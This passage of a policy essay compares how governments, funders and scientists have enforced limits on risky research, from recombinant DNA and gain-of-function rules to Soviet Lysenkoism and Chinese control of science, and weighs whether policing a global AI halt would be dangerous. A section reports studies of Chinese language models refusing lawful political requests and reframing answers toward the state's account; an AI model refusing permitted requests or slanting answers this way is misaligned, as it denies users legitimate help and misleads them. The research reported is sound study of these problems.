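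The internal checks were also weak. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interdepartmental review that licence applications do. An official can therefore impose a licence requirement on a whole model with less review than a single licence application would receive.

Anthropic could fight the designations in court, but how quickly the courts helped depended on the judge. Lin suspended the March measures within three weeks of the lawsuit. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to do so while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court considered financial harm to one company less important than judges interfering with military purchases during a war. Congress may narrow the power to designate companies. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*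 (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would forbid designating an American company merely for declining contract terms.

The government got a good deal of cooperation in June without broad acceptance. Anthropic shut down its models within hours, and another developer limited its release two weeks later. This is some evidence against the view that an enforcer needs people to believe in its authority, but it comes from large companies with famous products, and officials can easily find and threaten such companies.

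## Oversight of dangerous biology research

Officials can easily find a frontier AI company, but a dangerous germ could come from any of thousands of university, government and commercial laboratories. Over the past fifty years, researchers, expert advisers, funding agencies, a city council, Congress and the White House have each tried to limit the riskiest biology. Comparing their records shows how different enforcers have dealt with roughly the same hazard.

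### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to warn that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. Within two years researchers could splice genes from many organisms into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

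The signatories could not punish anyone, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. The field was small, and the people asking for the pause ran many of the laboratories that would otherwise have done the experiments first. Laboratories also lost little by waiting, since their rivals were waiting too and the pause lasted only about seven months.

The pause in experiments ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The riskier ones would need special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines. A federal advisory committee,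 which met in public, helped interpret and revise them.

The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and compliance was not perfect. In 1977 it emerged that a team in San Francisco had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team said it had destroyed the resulting material. The rules were relaxed as evidence came in. In 1979, government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, the rules required little more than ordinary laboratory care for most recombinant DNA experiments.

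Asilomar became the standard example of responsible science because the organisers raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt and paused experiments they wanted to do. Critics object that the organisers also decided which risks counted. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, although they were making public policy.

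Berg later replied that safety was the urgent question and left little time for anything else. This is a fair answer about human genes, which nobody could yet alter, but a weaker one about weapons, because Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. The critics' suspicion of self-interest fits the facts less well on the risk of accidents, since the Asilomar group seems to have overstated that risk when self-interested scientists would have understated it.

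### A citizens' board in Cambridge

The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no say at Asilomar. In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a laboratory in the city for moderately risky recombinant DNA work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on such experiments while a board of residents examined the question. The board had eight members, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer, but no molecular biologist.

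They spent several months questioning scientists on both sides and in January 1977 recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. The council enacted these recommendations in February. The ordinance covered private companies as well as universities, which closed a gap in the federal rules, and it created a city committee to oversee the work.

The board reached almost the same conclusion as the experts, after a delay of about seven months, although many researchers had feared that laypeople would ban what they did not understand. Its hearings let opponents speak, which may have helped them accept the result, as Tyler's work on fair procedures would predict. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away. Clear local rules may have attracted companies, though the nearby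 universities probably mattered more.

### Expert advisers and the bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu sometimes kills people who catch it from poultry, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Their results could help public health officers recognise dangerous mutations in nature, but could also help someone make a pandemic virus.

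The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that the NIH administers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals delayed publication. Flu researchers also voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, links the dispute to rules the government issued in February 2013 for research on certain pathogens, just after the researchers resumed their experiments.

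In March 2012 the board reversed its advice and supported publishing both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Members had seen new information, including Fouchier's clarification that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials had also found no workable way to share the withheld details only with people who needed them. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

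Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. He said the agenda was one-sided and several speakers had a stake in publication. The NIH denied any bias. New evidence is a good reason to change one's mind, and the six dissenting votes suggest that members felt free to disagree. But the NIH had paid for the research, ran the board and helped choose what it heard, so outsiders could not easily tell whether evidence or pressure had mattered more.

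A board that reviews a finished paper also acts very late. By December 2011 the viruses already existed, two laboratories knew how to make them, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

### Funders that police their own grants

A funding agency can act earlier because it reads the plan before the experiment begins. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, the pause covered work that made these viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through respiratory droplets. The pause first stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten.

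The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing such projects individually. The NIH would refer a risky proposal to a department panel, which would weigh its risks and benefits. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NIH had referred only four projects by July 2025. Researchers made three of them acceptable by changing them or removing parts, and the department did not fund the fourth.

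Four referrals in about eight years could mean that few proposals were dangerous enough to refer, or that the NIH was reluctant to refer those that were. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving certain listed pathogens and toxins, most of which would not have needed the panel's review. The public can hardly tell which explanation is right, because agencies reported the outcomes of their risk reviews to the White House but told the public much less. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they didn't publish such information because nobody required it.

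Critics say the NIH had a conflict of interest because it wanted to support good virology and also decided which virology was too dangerous. Their main example is coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the NIH funded through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how NIH scientists informally vetted a proposal in 2016, during the funding pause. According to the group, the reviewers discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let it proceed.

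The NIH required EcoHealth, as a condition of its grant, to report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report that mice infected with one altered virus became sicker than expected. A funder that relies on grant recipients to report their own dangerous results may learn of them too late.

None of this establishes that the research caused the COVID-19 pandemic. GAO found no source that identified an outbreak as the definite result of such experiments, although one of the eight experts it interviewed believed beyond a reasonable doubt that they had caused the pandemic. The experts split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Because there is so little agreement about the harm or the benefit, it matters a good deal who decides. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that some researchers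 wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, while others feared that restrictive rules would stifle valuable work without making anyone safer. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a separate board and require federal agencies to get its approval before funding high-risk research.

### What the pathogen laws cost

Congress used criminal law against the theft or misuse of germs. As *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* explains, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism law of 2002 led to rules on who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register, submit to inspection and have the authorities check their staff. According to *Pathogen Security*, the biologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman later suggested that such policies might hinder research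 on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable.

In 2010 M. Beatrice Dias and three co-authors tested this worry by counting papers on two listed pathogens, anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, before and after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. They found that both listed fields had grown, with more researchers, more papers and more collaboration between institutions. But authors joined and left these fields at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with the unlisted bacterium. The number of papers per million dollars of US research funding also fell, so each paper cost roughly two to five times as much.

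The laws probably caused only part of that increase. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, the government spent heavily on defence against germ weapons. Much of the money went to new laboratories and vaccine development, which produce few papers per dollar under any rules. Funding for the unlisted bacterium did not rise comparably, so comparing the fields cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra money. The study also covered only two pathogens, and counting papers is a poor measure of their quality. Still, the growth in both fields is fairly good evidence that strict rules need not drive scientists away if the government also funds the work.

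### The 2025 order

Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of this research, such as making bacteria produce insulin, is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a germ more dangerous to people. A new policy on these experiments was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

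The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. The work must also seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, such as helping the agent resist drugs, weakening immunity to it, changing which hosts it infects or recreating an extinct agent. The order ended federal funding for such research in China and in countries with inadequate oversight, and told officials to suspend it elsewhere until they completed a new policy, which was due within 120 days.

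| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any disease-causing agent or toxin |
| Projects stopped | 21 at first | More than 40 |
| Exceptions | Ten projects later exempted | NIH refused to consider requests |
| Duration | About three years | More than a year |

The order allowed exceptions, which agencies would have to report to the White House. But NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, that it would accept no requests for them. It also gave every grant recipient until 30 June to find and report any dangerous gain-of-function work that NIH had missed.

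The NIH leadership decided which grants stopped, and it overruled its own specialists. According to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that could fall under the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they judged did not. The NIH called this judgement inappropriate, and its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, directed them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Yet both the executive order and the NIH's own notice called for suspending research that met the definition, so somebody had to judge which projects did. A brief pause on doubtful cases would have been defensible while experts reviewed them, but the NIH left the grants suspended for more than a year.

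About half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that Memoli had flagged 172 more awards of various kinds for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other infection, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Researchers who study drug resistance often work with resistant strains, which probably explains why so many of their projects matched the wording of the order. The NIH also stopped some antibody studies that used no pathogen.

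Scientists objected quickly. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would leave the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. Some supporters of restrictions were unhappy for other reasons. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter control, gave the order only cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that the failure to produce it was very disappointing. The magazine also reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virology. If so, the suspensions were stopping work that few people feared but missing some of the research that had prompted them.

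### The 2026 policy

The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven outcomes, if the consequences could be severe. It also bans funding for "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. A new body must review research that might fall into the banned category. The government must name the body's members, who must have no conflicts of interest. The body should advise within 90 days where practicable and publish a yearly account of its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered.

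These are improvements on the 2017 framework. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that funders would no longer mark their own homework, but this is only partly true. The funding agencies set up the body, its members may include government officials, and the agency still decides after receiving its recommendation. The White House must approve the agencies' plans for carrying out the policy. Researchers who are rejected have no right of appeal under the policy.

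Even supporters of stricter control found the policy hard to interpret. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch's view that agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. The policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, so it is narrower than some of the criticism suggests. But a scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years. Gronvall pointed out that researchers run experiments because they can't predict the results. A cautious scientist might therefore avoid a whole subject, including its safe parts.

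The microbiologists' society would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and better training. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that this was wiser than risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. The policy only encourages private laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and closing this gap would probably require a new law. It also leaves purely computational biology mostly alone. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funds for it.

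The 2025 suspensions have continued since the policy appeared and will remain until the agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. One part of the policy allows 120 days for guidance and another part allows 180, so the wait could last into 2027. After the announcement, the NIH said that 40 projects would stay suspended, according to Reardon's report for *Science*, and the NIH has since paused several more.

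The choice of projects shows little sign of political misuse. Stopping tuberculosis and antibody studies looks more like an honest mistake caused by a broad definition and a rushed search, but the NIH did not correct it after 40 organisations objected.

### Which arrangement worked best

The recombinant DNA system has the best record of securing compliance while preserving good research. Researchers obeyed the original pause because people they respected had explained the danger, and they mostly obeyed the guidelines that followed because they also needed NIH money. The advisory committee kept revising the limits as experiments showed which fears were exaggerated. Cambridge gave the public a say and extended the rules to companies. The guidelines are still in force after nearly 50 years, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all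 biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk work.

The NIH enforced the 2025 suspensions through federal funding, so there was little doubt that the projects it named would comply. The suspensions did worse on research quality because the NIH discarded its specialists' judgement and refused to consider exceptions. The 2014 pause also relied on federal funding, but it covered a much narrower class of experiments and let some of them resume.

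Overseeing recombinant DNA research was easier than enforcing a limit on very dangerous research would be. Most of the feared experiments turned out to be safe, so a few violations did no known harm, but a few with a pandemic virus could be catastrophic. Biologists in the 1970s also depended on one public funder and gave up only a few months of work, whereas the richest AI companies need no grants and could lose billions by waiting.

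## Control of science and AI by authoritarian governments

American scientists who object to a research limit can sue, complain to Congress or write to a newspaper, though officials may ignore them. Soviet geneticists had very few such options after 1948, and Chinese scientists have few on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised the Soviet government bigger harvests. His first method, vernalization, meant chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. In 1929 leading plant scientists called it promising but advised thorough testing. Officials ordered farms to adopt it in 1931 anyway. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) explains that forced collectivisation had damaged agriculture and the government wanted quick results. Geneticists said they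 needed four or five years to breed new crop varieties, while Lysenko promised them in two or three.

By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious, and it sometimes made seeds less likely to germinate. Lysenko blamed these problems on enemies, which appealed to Stalin. Lysenko also rejected genes and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and in 1938 Lysenko became its president. Police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the academy's first president and a leading geneticist, in 1940. He starved to death in prison in 1943.

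Soviet biologists still taught genetics and criticised Lysenko until 1948. In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin for help, claiming that genetics served eugenics and racism. Stalin agreed, and personally reviewed the speech Lysenko was to give at the academy's session in August 1948. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted at once. Joseph Rapoport was the only one of the eight who never recanted. That autumn 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs, and several thousand people eventually lost their posts or rank. Officials also destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

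The purge removed the people best able to notice that Lysenko's methods were failing, and those who remained had reason to hide it. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to breed a high-yield wheat that resisted rust, but he told the session that his work was based on Lysenko's doctrine. Officials who believed him would have counted a success of genetics as evidence against genetics. Nikolai Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who led the country's main Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful".

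Soviet genetics could not recover until the country's leadership changed. By 1952 Stalin was allowing some criticism of Lysenko, but Stalin died the next year, and Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko. Lysenko lost the academy's presidency but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser, and genetics teaching and research did not return to normal until after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964.

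Soviet physics did better than biology. Party officials planned a similar session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but Borinskaya and colleagues say the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Stalin had good reason to listen to physicists, because a failed bomb would be harder to explain away than a bad harvest, which officials could blame on saboteurs. The protection was only partial, since the police had imprisoned the physicist Lev Landau for a year in 1938. But it later helped the biologists, because Landau and several leaders of the nuclear and space programmes signed the 1955 letter.

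A dictatorship that wanted powerful AI would probably protect the researchers who make models more capable, but it might not protect researchers who found that those models were dangerous.

### Approval for papers on the coronavirus

In early 2020 Chinese scientists published a burst of papers on the new coronavirus. They later retracted one that suggested, without firm evidence, that the virus had leaked from a Wuhan laboratory. According to the Associated Press, a laboratory at China's Center for Disease Control introduced new approval procedures on 24 February, citing instructions from President Xi Jinping.

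Universities soon received similar orders. *China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research* (Silver and Cyranoski, 2020) describes two notices that appear to come from the education ministry. The first, dated 10 March, told universities to get official approval before announcing results on the virus's origin, its spread, or treatments and vaccines. The second, dated 7 April, required ministry approval for any study of the virus's origin before researchers sent it to a journal or posted it online.

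Some scientists in China welcomed the vetting. A widely reported paper in January had named snakes as the source of the virus, based on evidence other scientists considered weak. Alice Hughes, a conservation biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought vetting would stop such work, and said the science ministry had approved one of her papers within 72 hours.

Quality was probably not the main concern, though. Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Strict Curbs on Coronavirus Research* reports that the April notice followed a meeting of the government's "public opinion management" team for the epidemic. In *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins*, Kang, Cheng and McNeil (2020) describe internal documents they obtained. On Xi's direct orders, the documents required a cabinet task force to approve any data or research on the virus's origin before publication.

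This control made it hard to interpret the lack of published results. Zhang Yongzhen, the first scientist to publish the virus's genetic sequence, told Kang and colleagues that Chinese researchers had looked for the source and not found it. That may well be true, but health officials had closed Zhang's laboratory in January, a day after he urged them to act, so outsiders could not be sure he would have felt free to say otherwise.

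Fear also kept information from the government. The Associated Press's *Toxic* reports that officials in Wuhan misled Beijing early in the outbreak to avoid blame.

### One approval process for safety and politics

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they restrict release more than research. China's draft export controls cover transfers of technology abroad. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that the Measures require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*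 reports that 988 services had completed this filing by 30 June 2026.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, gives developers the technical details. Some of its requirements would make sense in any country, but the same filing process also enforces the political rules.

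| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Check models for hidden backdoors and code for security flaws | Safety |
| Get people's consent before training on their personal information | Privacy |
| Produce nothing that incites subversion or harms the nation's image | Political control |
| Reject a data source if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" | Mixed |
| Keep at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 listed risks | Mixed |

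The 90 per cent test counts an answer as a failure whichever of the 31 risks it contains. Suppose testers sample 1,000 answers from each of two models. One reveals private information in 80 answers, so it scores 92 per cent and passes. The other criticises the Party in 110 answers, so it scores 89 per cent and fails. An outsider who learned only the results would think the second model was more dangerous.

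In practice the regulator seems to care a great deal about politics. Pan and Xu cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the regulator's audit teams focused on how models answer politically sensitive questions. AI companies have some say in the rules, since DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard. A research institute of the police ministry also helped draft it, but no group representing the people whose political speech the rules restrict took part.

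### What Chinese models refuse and distort

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general technological differences cannot fully explain it. But Pan and Xu caution that the comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

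Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. They also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or just express an opinion. The table shows the share of English-language requests that models refused.

| Request | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
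|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86% | 23% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Organising others | 60% | 15% |
| Expressing an opinion | 33% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people even when the cause was pro-government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective, and refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that this hurts the rulers too, because they learn about grievances and failed policies from criticism. The smaller gap in the American models suggests that some of this caution can arise without Chinese regulation.

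Counting how often AI models refuse to answer may miss a growing share of the political distortion in their output. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, mostly by asking them to describe politically sensitive images. Open refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 per cent, while answers that advanced the government's account rose from 4.8 to 33 per cent. Some answers, for example, described a detention facility as a "vocational skills education and training center". Users may find such answers harder to notice than a refusal, which at least lets them know to look elsewhere. The exact figures are uncertain because the models also differed in size and design, and human experts often disagreed about which answers were slanted.

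Chinese models also differ from one another. *R1dacted* (2025) found that another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Evidence is mixed on whether the censorship carries over into models built on Chinese ones. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance. However, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from DeepSeek's that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the original denied.

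### Public trust and the gene-edited babies

Harvard researchers surveyed more than 31,000 people in China between 2003 and 2016. In 2016, 93 per cent said they were satisfied with the central government. Only about 70 per cent were satisfied with their township government, so respondents were willing to criticise some officials. They also had real reasons to be satisfied, since incomes had risen enormously.

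China has also enforced some research limits firmly. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. More than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned the experiment. A court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. The government could act quickly because most experts agreed about the danger, and their criticism did not threaten the Party. Experts have a much harder time telling such a government that one of its own limits is mistaken.

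People who fear punishment may lie in a survey, which political scientists call preference falsification. A list experiment can reduce this problem. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same question with a fourth statement added, "I support the Party". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.45, the difference suggests that 65 per cent support the Party, though no individual has revealed an opinion.

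Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in China. More than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments gave an estimate of between 50 and 70 per cent. The true figure could be lower if some respondents still didn't trust the survey, or higher if some hurried through the longer list and undercounted.

A list experiment can reduce the effect of fear on people's answers, but it can't correct for censorship, because someone who has never heard about an enforcer's mistakes may trust it sincerely. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. High trust in a censoring government is therefore some evidence that people accept its authority, but very weak evidence that the authority is justified. It is even weaker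 evidence that a particular research limit is accurate, because respondents may never have been free to read the case against it.

### What can happen under elected governments

Elected governments can also interfere with research for political reasons. In April 2020 President Trump shelved an American-funded project to find dangerous animal diseases in China and South-East Asia. According to Kang and colleagues, this also complicated the search for the origin of Covid-19. Scientists in a democracy may keep quiet about a bad rule if the agency behind the rule also decides on their next grant.

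Elected governments can also impose political tests on AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", which leaves officials to decide what is neutral. The order covers only government purchases, so a company can refuse and sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails the political test cannot lawfully offer its model to the public. But if an elected government required a licence for every frontier model, it could add a political condition to a safety test in much the same way. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that methods for making models safer can also serve censors.

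An elected government would find it much harder to make a false doctrine compulsory for sixteen years. Stalin and Khrushchev could protect Lysenko because they controlled the universities, the press, the courts and the police, and no voter could remove them. In the United States, a scientist like Lysenko would face hostile journalists, rival universities and eventually a new president. But secrecy would weaken these checks. If one federal office classified most frontier AI research, its mistakes about what was dangerous might go uncorrected through several elections.

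## The argument that enforcing a halt is more dangerous than AI

A government that misjudges AI research in its own country still has foreign rivals and foreign critics. The enforcer of a worldwide halt might have neither, and some opponents of a halt think such an enforcer would be more dangerous than AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A worldwide halt would need intrusive policing, because anyone who cheated could gain enormously.
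2. Whoever held that much power would probably abuse it or refuse to give it up.
3. A permanent global tyranny would be about as bad as the AI disaster that the halt aims to prevent.
4. A halt would therefore do more harm than good.

The conclusion depends on the three claims before it, but also on how likely each disaster is and how likely tyranny would be if nobody restricted AI.

### Belrose, Barnett and Hanson

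The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposes both partial and global pauses in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). If only some countries paused, their safety researchers would have to work with old, weak models, and reckless work would move abroad or underground. Chips would also keep improving. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in a decade, so lifting the pause could set off a sudden jump in capability. A global pause would keep research from moving abroad, but Belrose thinks enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny unacceptably.

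Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate, objects mainly to long halts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that tax havens survive, even though most governments want to get rid of them, because each one profits from refusing to cooperate, and that a country that broke an AI ban could profit far more. Barnett also expects cheating to get cheaper. He estimates that training a human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations, which would have cost about $1 million in 2023 and is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Even if a ban on chip-making raised hardware prices tenfold, ordinary progress might bring them back down within about a decade. He concludes that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a "global police state", though he admits this is uncertain and doesn't accuse supporters of a halt of wanting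 one.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026). He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years. At the slow end of his range, a threefold fall each year, this would take a little over six years. To keep restricting that capability, an enforcer would have to watch more and more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers. No natural line between AI and other software would stop it from expanding further, and agencies tend to expand anyway. An enforcer that restricted only the most powerful systems of the day could ignore older ones, but Hanson thinks even this would in effect need a world government.

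These cost trends reflect the work of thousands of people trying to make AI cheaper. A halt that stopped most of that work would slow the trends, so the enforcer's job might grow more slowly than Barnett and Hanson expect.

Hanson ends by asking how bad the danger from AI is, since a bad enough problem can justify a risky remedy. In a reply to a reader, he said that the chance of AIs soon killing everyone is low, and that a successful AI civilisation would have high value even without humans. Someone who disagrees with him on both points could accept everything he says about regulators and still want a halt.

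### How much policing a halt would need

Scher's study of an international halt lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on AI research.

| Target | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, review of research plans, software that monitors employees' devices |
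| Chips that owners have declared | 5 | Checks on training runs, automated screening of what people ask models to do |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Limits on building AI that can do AI research, tighter security for algorithms |

These methods differ greatly in how intrusive they are. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI enforcer could copy this without watching anybody. At the other extreme, researchers might have to work in sealed rooms without their phones, on computers that report to foreign inspectors. Scher doesn't endorse every method, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Whistleblowing is hard to abuse, but a state that can intercept researchers' messages to look for illegal experiments can also read what they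 say about the government.

The best support for the claim about intrusive policing is that about half of the innovations in the study Scher cites needed fewer than eight H100 chips, too few for inspectors to find reliably. (Peter Barnett, who published that study in 2025, is not Matthew Barnett.)

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint but takes this problem seriously. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than controls on chips.

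But Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by policing computing power alone. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leaders stopped, a cheat with a tenth of their computing power would need a little over three halvings, or just over two years, to catch up. A cheat with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt, so catching up would take longer, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. The amount of policing needed therefore depends heavily on how long the halt has to last.

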